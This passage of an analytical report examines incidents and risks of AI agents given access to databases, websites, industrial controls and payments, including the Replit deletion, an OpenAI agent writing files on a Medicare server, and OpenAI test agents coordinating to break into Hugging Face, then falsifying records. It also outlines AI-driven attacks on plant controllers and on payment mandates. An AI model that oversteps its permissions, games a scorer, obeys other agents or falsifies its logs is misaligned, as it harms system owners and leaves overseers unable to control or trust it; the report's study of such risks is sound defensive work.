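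Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's freeze had been an instruction, which reaches the model as text that it may or may not follow. Separating the databases restricts the agent's permissions, so an agent that can only access a development copy cannot delete live data, however badly it misjudges what its user wants. The restriction hinders the user very little, since most coding work can be done on a copy.

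A smaller incident is harder for the user to fix. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), relaying an ABC News report, describes an AI assistant whose user wanted it to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system so it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The directorate gives this as an example of *specification gaming*, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant.

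An assistant that books classes needs access to a booking account, so the user had no obvious permission to revoke. The gym's software apparently let a customer's account do things that only staff should be able to do. That may have been harmless for years, because few customers would spend hours looking for a way into a class. An agent will try many more things than a person would, so websites that have relied on customers giving up will have to start enforcing their own rules.

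### A research task that reached a Medicare server

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent got non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had connected the agent to Medicare. On 19 June 2026, the agent, an internal one running without the safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then retrieved both public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal.

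OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

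Some security researchers doubt that this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that in archived copies of the website, its own code directed visitors to an address that required no login. Albanese had said that the agent got around blocks that kept refusing its requests. When the doubts emerged, neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's logs, which would do much to settle the matter.

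An open address doesn't explain the test file, though it might explain how the agent got in. OpenAI said in an email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and Services Australia's security staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. Most likely the site was badly protected and the agent also did more there than an ordinary visitor would. The agent's task was to find out about medical spending, and writing files to a government server was not part of that task.

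Narrower permissions could have prevented it, but with greater drawbacks than in Replit's case. OpenAI could have restricted the agent to a list of approved sites, but that would also have blocked a lot of legitimate research. Letting the agent read any public page while blocking unusual requests might have worked better, though someone would have to define "unusual" for every website in advance.

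OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access, but the agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this service as a message board, posting more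 than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a shortcut to the answers, but they didn't rely on it because they expected the automated scorer to check how they had found each answer as well as whether it was right. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The break-in was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found.

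Over several days they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, which a great deal of other software depends on.

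The incident had elements of both steering and overreach. No outsider was directing the agents, but they directed one another. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but paused, writing in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. This works much as prompt injection does, except that the text came from another copy of an AI model working on a different task. Some agents refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", but METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

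This weakens the case for making a system safer by dividing its devices among separate agents. The lower loss in the 12-device example depended on the agents being unable to influence one another, and OpenAI had assumed the same about its sandboxes. A single shared service, which OpenAI provided for installing software, made that assumption false. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Household agents that share a calendar, a message broker or a folder have at least as much opportunity to influence one another.

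On paper, the agents in the break-in had very little access. But the package service was allowed to contact the internet to download software, and the agents got it to make other requests for them. The service was a confused deputy, here using its authority on behalf of agents that lacked it. An operator therefore can't learn everything an agent can do by reading its own list of permissions, because the agent can also act through any program it can get to make requests for it.

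This is limited evidence about agents that people use at home or at work, because the main model was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, the agents' task was to break into things, and OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Even after a reduction that large, a company that runs millions of agents would still have some that behaved this way.

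METR's investigation had several constraints. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says these removals did not affect its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. METR could not run experiments on the main model. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The falsifications they saw were small tests, but larger ones would have been harder to spot.

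Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, still without knowing whose agents they were. It first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused to process the data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI, which had not been running its reasoning monitors on these tests, got its own alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

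### Whose permissions would have helped

None of the seven cases came close to a catastrophe, and they can't give a rate of misuse. Someone noticed each case and made it public, so the set probably over-represents agents that left obvious traces.

Tighter limits would have prevented or reduced the harm in nearly every case, which counts against the premise that restricting permissions cannot close the gap. But the person who connected the agent could have set those limits in only some cases. The vacuum owners depended on DJI to set them, and Services Australia depended partly on OpenAI. In the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, the agents reached systems that nobody had connected them to. An operator counting connections would have rated these agents among the safest, which weakens the case for linking danger to the number of connections.

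In the table, "granted" means that someone gave the agent access that the task needed, "excessive" means that the access went beyond what the task needed, and "obtained" means that the agent got the access for itself.

| Case | Access | Would narrower permissions have prevented the harm? | How it was noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini invitations (test, 2025) | Granted | Mostly, if Gemini had needed the user's confirmation before acting on home devices | The researchers ran the attacks and told Google |
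| Forged messages in a home (test, 2026) | Excessive: anyone with the broker's credentials could send any command | Yes, if the broker had verified senders and limited what each could post | The researchers were testing for it |
| DJI Romo vacuums (February 2026) | Excessive: one owner's credential worked for thousands of vacuums; no agent ran them | Yes, but only DJI could have imposed them | An owner found it by accident |
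| Replit database (July 2025) | Excessive: the agent could change live data | Yes, by limiting it to a development copy | The user noticed while working with the agent |
| Gym booking (reported August 2026) | Excessive: the booking system apparently let a customer's account do what only staff should | Yes, but only the gym could have imposed them | ABC News reported it |
| Medicare portal (June 2026) | Obtained, though the site may have left the way in open | Probably, but a strict list of approved sites would also have blocked useful research | OpenAI's retrospective review, by 12 August |
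| Hugging Face (July 2026) | Obtained, through a shared service that the agents were allowed to use | Not by narrowing the agents' own list; isolating the shared service might have | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring, days before OpenAI's alert |

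## Agents in industrial control systems

A chemical plant or a waterworks can hurt thousands of people, far more than a household boiler or a company database can. But these plants have run under automatic control for decades, and their engineers planned for broken sensors and careless operators, so most have protections that a smart home lacks. The danger of adding an AI agent depends on what equipment it can command and whether the protections still work when the agent is wrong.

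### Controllers, control rooms and the Purdue levels

A *programmable logic controller* (PLC) is a rugged computer that reads sensors and operates valves, pumps and motors. It repeats a short program, often many times a second. In a town's water tower, the program might start a pump when the water drops below two metres and stop it at four.

*Supervisory control and data acquisition* (SCADA) software collects readings from many controllers, displays them and sends operators' commands back. An operator could use it to raise the tower's upper limit from four metres to five. Many controllers accept such a change from any computer that can reach them, so a plant's security depends heavily on which computers have that access.

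The Purdue model sorts industrial equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. In guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partners use the levels to describe where AI fits.

| Level | Equipment | In the water example | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | The level sensor and the pump | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | The controller that starts the pump | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
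| 2 | SCADA software and operator screens | The screen showing the tower | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including databases of past readings | Records from every tower and pump | Models that predict maintenance needs or advise operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing and maintenance budgets | Language models and agents, sometimes working on exported plant data |

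A predictive model at level 3 might estimate how many days a pump's bearing will last. It can be wrong, but it reads and produces only numbers, so prompt injection isn't a concern. CISA and its partners argue for keeping language models at higher levels because these models can invent plausible readings and usually include some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. They also warn that AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing. The guidance tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

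Only the firewalls between levels block traffic, and a new product can bypass them without anyone intending it. According to the guidance, some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Such a device belongs at level 1 but exchanges data with its maker's servers outside the plant. Its buyer may think of it as an ordinary controller. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether a product can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to negotiate the right to turn its AI features off.

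### Agents with access to live equipment

Few public accounts describe an agent with *write access* to live industrial equipment, which lets it change settings or send commands. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), by the security company's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, comes closest. Lee reports serious discussions and "some early deployments" of agents that make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He names no companies or sites, so outsiders can't check what these agents may do without approval.

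Lee has a reason to stress the danger because Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, but he also hears from customers about what they are installing. He says boards and investors are pressing for AI so hard that companies cut their testing short. He also says too many operators don't monitor their OT networks at all, so they struggle to find out why something went wrong. If an agent made a bad decision on such a network, the operator might well record it as an equipment fault. Companies also have good reason not to publish how their control systems work. The lack of known accidents is therefore weak evidence that agents are rare or safe in these settings.

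Batteries are a plausible place to start using agents. When to charge one depends mostly on prices and forecasts, and a bad decision usually wastes money rather than causing deaths, unless one agent controls enough batteries to disturb the grid.

### What attackers' AI has reached

Much more is publicly known about AI that attacks industrial systems. In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported on tests in which frontier AI models attacked a mock factory in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working plant. Booz Allen isolated the testbed and told the models only where the network's boundaries were.

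*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios. In one run, a model got from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found a robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action first.

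The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. They worked much faster, completing in a single run what used to take several specialists days. Firewalls and other defences delayed them or raised alerts. One controller did not initially respond to a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, but the models often found another way to proceed.

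One of those routes ran through a SCADA gateway that had open, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. An operator who linked an agent to that gateway would give it access to all 14 devices through one connection, so a count of connections can be misleading. The model also noted that it could command the controllers while making "the operator screens lie". A supervisor who relied on those screens would be approving actions based on false readings, so human approval protects a plant only if the supervisor has another way to see what the equipment is doing.

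The attack took sixteen minutes in one run on one testbed, and would probably have taken longer at a plant without default passwords. Booz Allen chose the testbed and the objectives, and it also has a commercial interest, as its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems. Its tests are good evidence that current models can carry out such an attack, but they provide little evidence about what fraction of real plants an attack would succeed against.

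Frenos, a company that looks for weaknesses in its clients' industrial systems, tested how well AI models could plan attacks rather than carry them out. It ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). In 2,520 of those tests, the model had to construct a complete attack plan from information about a target. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of these attempts, while three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest American one succeeded 5.2% of the time and the strongest foreign one 36.2%.

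This spread in scores is hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. A model can score badly because it refuses or because it plans poorly, and an attacker is more likely to get around a refusal than to fix poor planning. Frenos says its setup was simple and that better tools might have raised the scores. But a plan that looks complete can fail at a real plant if the equipment doesn't match the documentation. Like Booz Allen, Frenos sells services that become more attractive when results are alarming.

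Government tests also found strong attacking ability, though mainly against office computers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardened simulation of a company network, which had no deliberately planted way in and no active defenders. The network corresponds roughly to Purdue levels 4 and 5, so an attacker who controlled it would still have to reach physical equipment such as pumps. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* included a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and a longer attack on a corporate network. Performance rose steadily each time the computing power per attempt was multiplied, and it showed no plateau. A well-funded attacker can therefore buy better results, although each further gain costs several times as much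 as the one before.

Attackers are also using AI against real controllers. In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of a campaign against controllers in American factories, energy companies, waterworks and other sites (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers use AI to write scripts that pass for legitimate monitoring tools, and they look for internet-accessible controllers with outdated software or weak passwords. The agencies believe this is probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, so it is evidence of intent and growing skill rather than of an AI-caused outage.

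Other attacks have already done physical damage. Pogorelec reports that over six months, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. These attacks were serious for the towns concerned, but far less severe than the prolonged loss of an essential service across a region.

### What an operator's own agent would add

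A critic of the argument against connecting agents could accept all of this and still object that the attackers brought their own AI and would have got into the same plants if no operator had installed an agent. Often they didn't need to find a flaw. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group, which US agencies believe is linked to Iran, that connected to exposed controllers using the vendors' own configuration software. Some owners don't know their equipment is exposed because a contractor set up the remote access. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that operators should "stop giving attackers a path" to critical systems.

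The critic is right about this evidence. Taking controllers off the internet would stop more of these attacks than any restriction on operators' agents. An installed agent increases the risk only if it provides something that an exposed controller doesn't.

An AI agent could provide a path into a plant that has no controllers exposed to the internet. An agent that reads suppliers' emails on the business network and adjusts pumps needs a permanent opening through the firewalls between that network and the pumps' controllers. Even if the operator has closed every other route from the internet, an outsider can then send text to the agent that adjusts the pumps. For this reason, CISA and its partners recommend against giving AI systems persistent access into the operational technology (OT) network.

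The agent could also provide knowledge of the industrial process, which few attackers have had. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder left refrigeration valves open and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors, according to Help Net Security. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the attacker had to know which valve positions would wreck the machinery. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had a working spreading mechanism, but its sabotage function was unfinished and a coding error made it delete itself.

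AI is already supplying some of this knowledge. When an attacker broke into the business network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, Claude identified the industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attack on the gateway failed because the utility had good passwords, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway. A general-purpose model can explain how refrigeration works, but it can't identify the valves at a particular plant. An agent that runs the plant would have diagrams, operating limits and maintenance records, and anyone controlling it could ask for an outcome without understanding the machinery. Attackers evidently want this information. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, summarising research by Dragos, describes intruders in 2025 mapping the control loops that run physical equipment.

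An agent can do damage without an attacker. Researchers at the security company Forescout gave Claude Code access to a live controller and worked with it to adapt an existing attack on a similar controller. The final stage of getting their own code to run took more than eight hours of sessions and $535.74 in AI usage, and the researchers repeatedly had to steer the AI away from dead ends. They then asked it to extend the attack, and one of its attempts to do so overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and broke the device for good.

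Forescout concludes that an authorised agent taking the wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate danger than an agent deciding to attack. That seems right, but this experiment supports it only weakly, because writing attack code for a controller's memory is far riskier than adjusting a pump through its normal commands, and the incident involved a single device. The incident does show that an agent's mistake can leave equipment needing replacement, which can take much longer than restoring a database.

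### One-way links, safety systems and manual control

An operator who can't be sure that an agent will behave can still limit the harm it does if it misbehaves. The simplest limit is a *unidirectional gateway*, which lets data leave the plant but not enter it. In a common design, the plant side has only a light transmitter and the outside has only a receiver, so no command can travel back, whatever software runs at either end. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer for data that has to reach business networks. An agent at level 4 could then read every pump's vibration and recommend repairs, but it couldn't switch a pump off.

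A one-way link that lets data out of the control system but not back in removes nearly all the direct danger from an agent that only gives advice. It doesn't work for an agent that is meant to control equipment, because commands would have to travel in the blocked direction. An agent that only gives advice can still cause harm if people follow bad advice. Help Net Security describes fast16, sabotage software with components from 2005, which corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching machinery or giving the engineers any sign that something was wrong. A compromised agent behind a perfect one-way link could mislead a maintenance team in a similar way, though the team would have time to check its advice before acting on it.

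Many hazardous plants also have a *safety system*, a separate set of sensors and controllers that shuts the process down when a reading goes past a limit. Suppose a tank can withstand 10 bar of pressure and the ordinary controller holds it at 6. If an agent sets the target to 15, by mistake or because someone tricked it, the safety system closes the feed at 8. If that fails, a spring-loaded valve opens at 10 and releases the excess pressure without any electronics.

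This arrangement is strong when the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the agent pushes the pressure too high ten times a year, and the safety system and the valve each fail one time in a hundred. Then both fail together one time in 10,000, so the tank bursts once in a thousand years on average. An agent that made this error ten times as often would still burst the tank only once a century, so the agent's error rate matters much less than it would in a smart home. But if someone disables the safety system first, only the valve is left, and at the original error rate the tank bursts once every ten years on average.

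Mechanical protection has gaps. Whatever protection the Israeli food producer's compressors had did not prevent damage to them. A spring valve responds only to pressure, so it won't stop a pump from adding too much chlorine to drinking water. A utility could guard against that by installing a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount even at full speed, but only if its engineers anticipated the hazard.

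A safety system protects people and equipment by stopping the service. A paint factory that shuts down loses a few hours of production, but at a waterworks or power station, the shutdown may be what the attacker wanted, and a false alarm could cause it as easily as a real hazard. An undamaged plant can usually restart within hours or days, so a single shutdown would not be a catastrophe, but many at once could cause problems for the grid.

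When automation fails, staff may be able to run the plant by hand. CISA and its partners tell operators to make sure that AI-enabled processes can revert to manual control or traditional automation, and they warn that people who rely on AI lose the skills this takes. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. A gauge on the pipe helps because nobody can falsify it through the SCADA screens. But a company that uses agents to run 40 remote pumping stations from one office has probably let most of its local staff go, and a crew large enough to run one station by hand is too small to run them all. Manual fallback gets weaker as operators connect more sites, unless they keep paying staff they rarely need.

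### Triton and attacks on safety systems

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware that investigators called Triton. The malware could reprogram the plant's safety system, a Triconex product made by Schneider Electric, so that the system might not have acted in an emergency. The attackers accidentally caused a fault, the controllers shut the plant down as designed, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. The attack caused no explosion or injuries. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

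Triton is important for the premise that some combinations of access are catastrophic. Most industrial attacks threaten one site's output, but a single chemical plant can cause mass loss of life if its protections fail. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, when several of the plant's safety systems were out of service. An attacker who controlled both the process and the safety system could try to create those conditions deliberately. The Triton attempt in 2017 required specialists and failed. Forescout's researchers have since shown that an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge, though this also took substantial expertise.

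AI may be making that expertise easier to obtain. The targets listed in the Siemens advisory include the S7-1500 line's safety controllers, which can run ordinary control and safety programs on the same device. Sharing a device saves the owner money and wiring, but anyone who reaches it to get at one program has also reached the other. The independence in the tank example then depends on software and passwords.

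Operators can keep their own agents away from safety systems without making the agents less useful, since an agent that schedules production has no reason to reprogram an emergency shutdown. Triton's attackers had no permission to reprogram anything and came in over the network. The Triconex controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked the reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes. Nobody can turn the key remotely, so the switch would work equally well against a hijacked agent, provided that staff turn it back after each maintenance visit.

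## Agents that can move money

Payment systems have no physical safeguards like key switches or spring valves, so nearly all the limits on an agent that moves money are in software. Losses are harder to limit when the agent can place trades than when it can only make payments. An agent allowed to pay out $4,000 can lose at most that amount, but one that trades with $4,000 can lose more if the broker lends it money or lets it sell shares it doesn't own. A cap on the size of each order won't prevent this, since the agent can place many orders.

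### What a signed mandate records

A bank that receives an order from an agent can't easily tell whether the customer wanted it. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to solve this. AP2 relies on *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what a user approved. The signature lets a bank or shop check who signed the mandate and whether anyone has altered it since. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, supported AP2's launch in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

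Suppose a customer wants her agent to buy dog food every month while she travels. The agent drafts an *open mandate* with the kinds of limits that AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines: at most $60 per payment, one payment a month, 12 payments and $600 in total, two named shops and one credit card. She sees these limits on an approval screen and authorises the mandate there. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software, not a language model, to run this screen.

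Weeks later the agent fills a basket for $52, and the shop signs the basket and its price. The agent then signs a *closed mandate* for that purchase and sends it, with the open mandate, to the company that holds her card details. That company's software checks the amount, the shop, the date and the total spent so far, and releases a payment credential only if all four are within the limits. The shop checks a matching mandate that covers the goods. If the customer is present, she can skip the open mandate and approve the final basket herself.

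The checks run outside the model, so a planted instruction to buy a $900 television would fail even if it fooled the agent. But the budget works only if whoever enforces it knows about every earlier payment. If a mandate allowed two cards from different banks and the banks didn't share a running total, each could approve spending up to the full budget. A bank could also misread the units. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples is 100.50, which looks like dollars. A bank that read 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would allow payments a hundred times too large.

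### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

A signature proves what someone approved, but not that they wanted it. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2's current version and rated eight as high-risk in at least one setup. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight threats in five attacks.

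In one attack, a user asked an agent for a camera costing no more than $50. A dishonest merchant used its sales terms and price quote to influence the agent, which prepared a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who could receive the money. The approval screen described the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout. The user agreed, the merchant charged $80, and every signature was valid. To prevent this, Aviv and colleagues propose a fixed rule outside the model that rejects any ceiling above the user's own, and an approval screen that states the exact maximum.

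Losing $30 is a nuisance, but the merchant could try the same attack on every customer whose agent had the same weakness. Another attack shows how a flaw at one company can expose many others. A payment platform stored all its merchants' credentials together without recording which merchant each belonged to, so a small merchant could obtain credentials for a rival's customers. As with DJI's vacuums, only the platform could have prevented this. The study did not test whether banks and card networks would have caught the resulting payments, and their fraud checks might well have stopped some.

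Earlier work, including *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), dealt with attackers who reuse a valid mandate or apply it to a different purchase. Google added defences against reuse in the current version, released in April 2026.

AP2 is still at an early stage, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes sample agents that shop through mock payment providers. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, is developing specifications from AP2 and a Mastercard scheme called Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is working on a separate framework that would show the companies handling a card payment what the customer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts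 that several standards will coexist. That may be good for competition, but it means that no single company is likely to see every payment agents make.

### Ten thousand agents with one flaw

An agent limited to $200 a payment and 20 payments a day can spend at most $4,000 a day. If 10,000 such agents share a flaw that lets an attacker direct their payments, the attacker can take $40 million a day without exceeding anyone's limit. None of the limits that AP2 lists would prevent this, because each applies to one user's mandate. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but software that checks one mandate can't enforce a total across all users unless it also has a record of their payments.

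A single agent's limits can add up in the same way. Dakota, a payments company, gives each payee a separate budget, so adding a payee raises the total an agent can spend without anyone approving a larger amount. Its software therefore blocks new payees unless the rule also includes an overall ceiling.

A company running 10,000 agents could set a similar ceiling for all of them. Suppose the agents normally spend $20 a day each, or $200,000 in total, and the company caps the total at $1 million a day. It could also hold each payment for 24 hours before settling it. The table shows the loss, assuming that the attacker spends a steady $40 million a day until something stops the payments, and that the company cancels all unsettled payments once it finds the flaw. The calculation ignores honest payments.

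| Protection | Loss if found after 12 hours | Loss if found after 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each agent only | $20 million | $60 million |
| System-wide cap of $1 million a day | $1 million | $2 million |
| 24-hour settlement delay | $0 | $20 million |
| Cap and delay | $0 | $1 million |

The cap works even before anyone notices the attack, and it also helps people notice, since the attacker would reach it in 36 minutes. After that it blocks honest customers for the rest of the day, so someone could trigger it on purpose just to cause disruption. The delay prevents any loss if the company finds the flaw within a day, but it does not help if nobody is looking. It is also impractical for purchases such as taxi rides, where the seller wants to be sure of payment immediately.

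The company would have to raise the cap as its legitimate business grew. With 100,000 agents, it would need a cap of about $10 million. The possible loss would therefore still grow in proportion to the number of agents, though from a level 40 times lower. Premise 2 requires faster growth than that.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock markets already have programs that can spend money faster than people can react. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US share trader, was using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders after they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Investors rescued the company within days, and a competitor later took it over.

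The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders that would push the total past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks, so a customer's trading program can't loosen its own limits.

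The rule was in force when Knight lost the money. The SEC found in 2013 that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't linked it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

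Automatic limits do help when they are connected. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order to sell $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The limits prevented most of the damage but were far too loose, since they let through an order more than 3,000 times the intended size.

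For payment agents, the equivalent would be a cap on total spending that the agent's provider, a bank or a card network enforces with separate software. Each could limit only the payments it handles, so an attacker who controlled agents using five networks could spend up to the sum of five caps, which is still much better than no cap.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the largest crypto theft on record. The money came from *hot wallets*, accounts that an exchange keeps online to pay customers quickly. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026), Binance said the compromise occurred at 20:05 UTC on 29 October and suspended withdrawals. At the limits in the earlier example, 10,000 hijacked agents would have needed more than five months to spend as much.

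The attackers had been preparing since June. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports from Binance's account that they used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool to compromise two engineers' computers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more. Nine days later they drained the wallets through another engineer's computer.

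Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the internal AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The attackers otherwise relied on familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission broader than necessary. Segal says, "None of it required a model." Security staff have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, but few have considered the AI that a company has already installed.

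Segal's argument supports premise 1, because the tool evidently gave the intruders another way to move between computers. It is weaker evidence that AI made the theft possible, since intruders have long used stolen passwords to move through company networks, and these intruders were already reusing credentials. The broad deployment permission may well have mattered more, since a narrower one could have kept a compromised laptop from reaching the wallets.

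Binance responded by investing more in AI-enabled detection and planning a fund for security research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Better detection might have caught the intruders during the months they spent inside. A fixed hourly limit on withdrawals from the hot wallets would have reduced the loss however they got in, unless the same deployment permission also let them change the limit.

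### Payments that can be reversed and payments that cannot

When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent card payment, the bank can often take the money back from the merchant through a *chargeback*. US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. The loss usually falls on a bank or merchant that can absorb it and has good reason to prevent more fraud.

Nobody can normally reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer, because no central operator has the power to do so. Some stolen money may still be recoverable, because exchanges and the issuers of some *stablecoins* (tokens meant to hold a fixed value) can freeze accounts that receive it. Binance said $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, according to AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026). That is about 45% of the amount stolen, but stopping it depended on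 other companies acting before the thieves moved the money on.

AP2 works with both cards and stablecoins, so a customer could sign the same $200 limit for a card payment, which her bank can reverse, and a stablecoin payment, which nobody can. A sensible limit for the stablecoin payment would be much lower. A signed mandate might also make a card payment harder to dispute. AP2 suggests that card networks use mandates as evidence of what the customer agreed to, but the customer who wanted a $50 camera had signed for $80. If card networks treat such signatures as conclusive, customers will lose some of the protection that makes card fraud tolerable.

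### When a loss threatens the financial system

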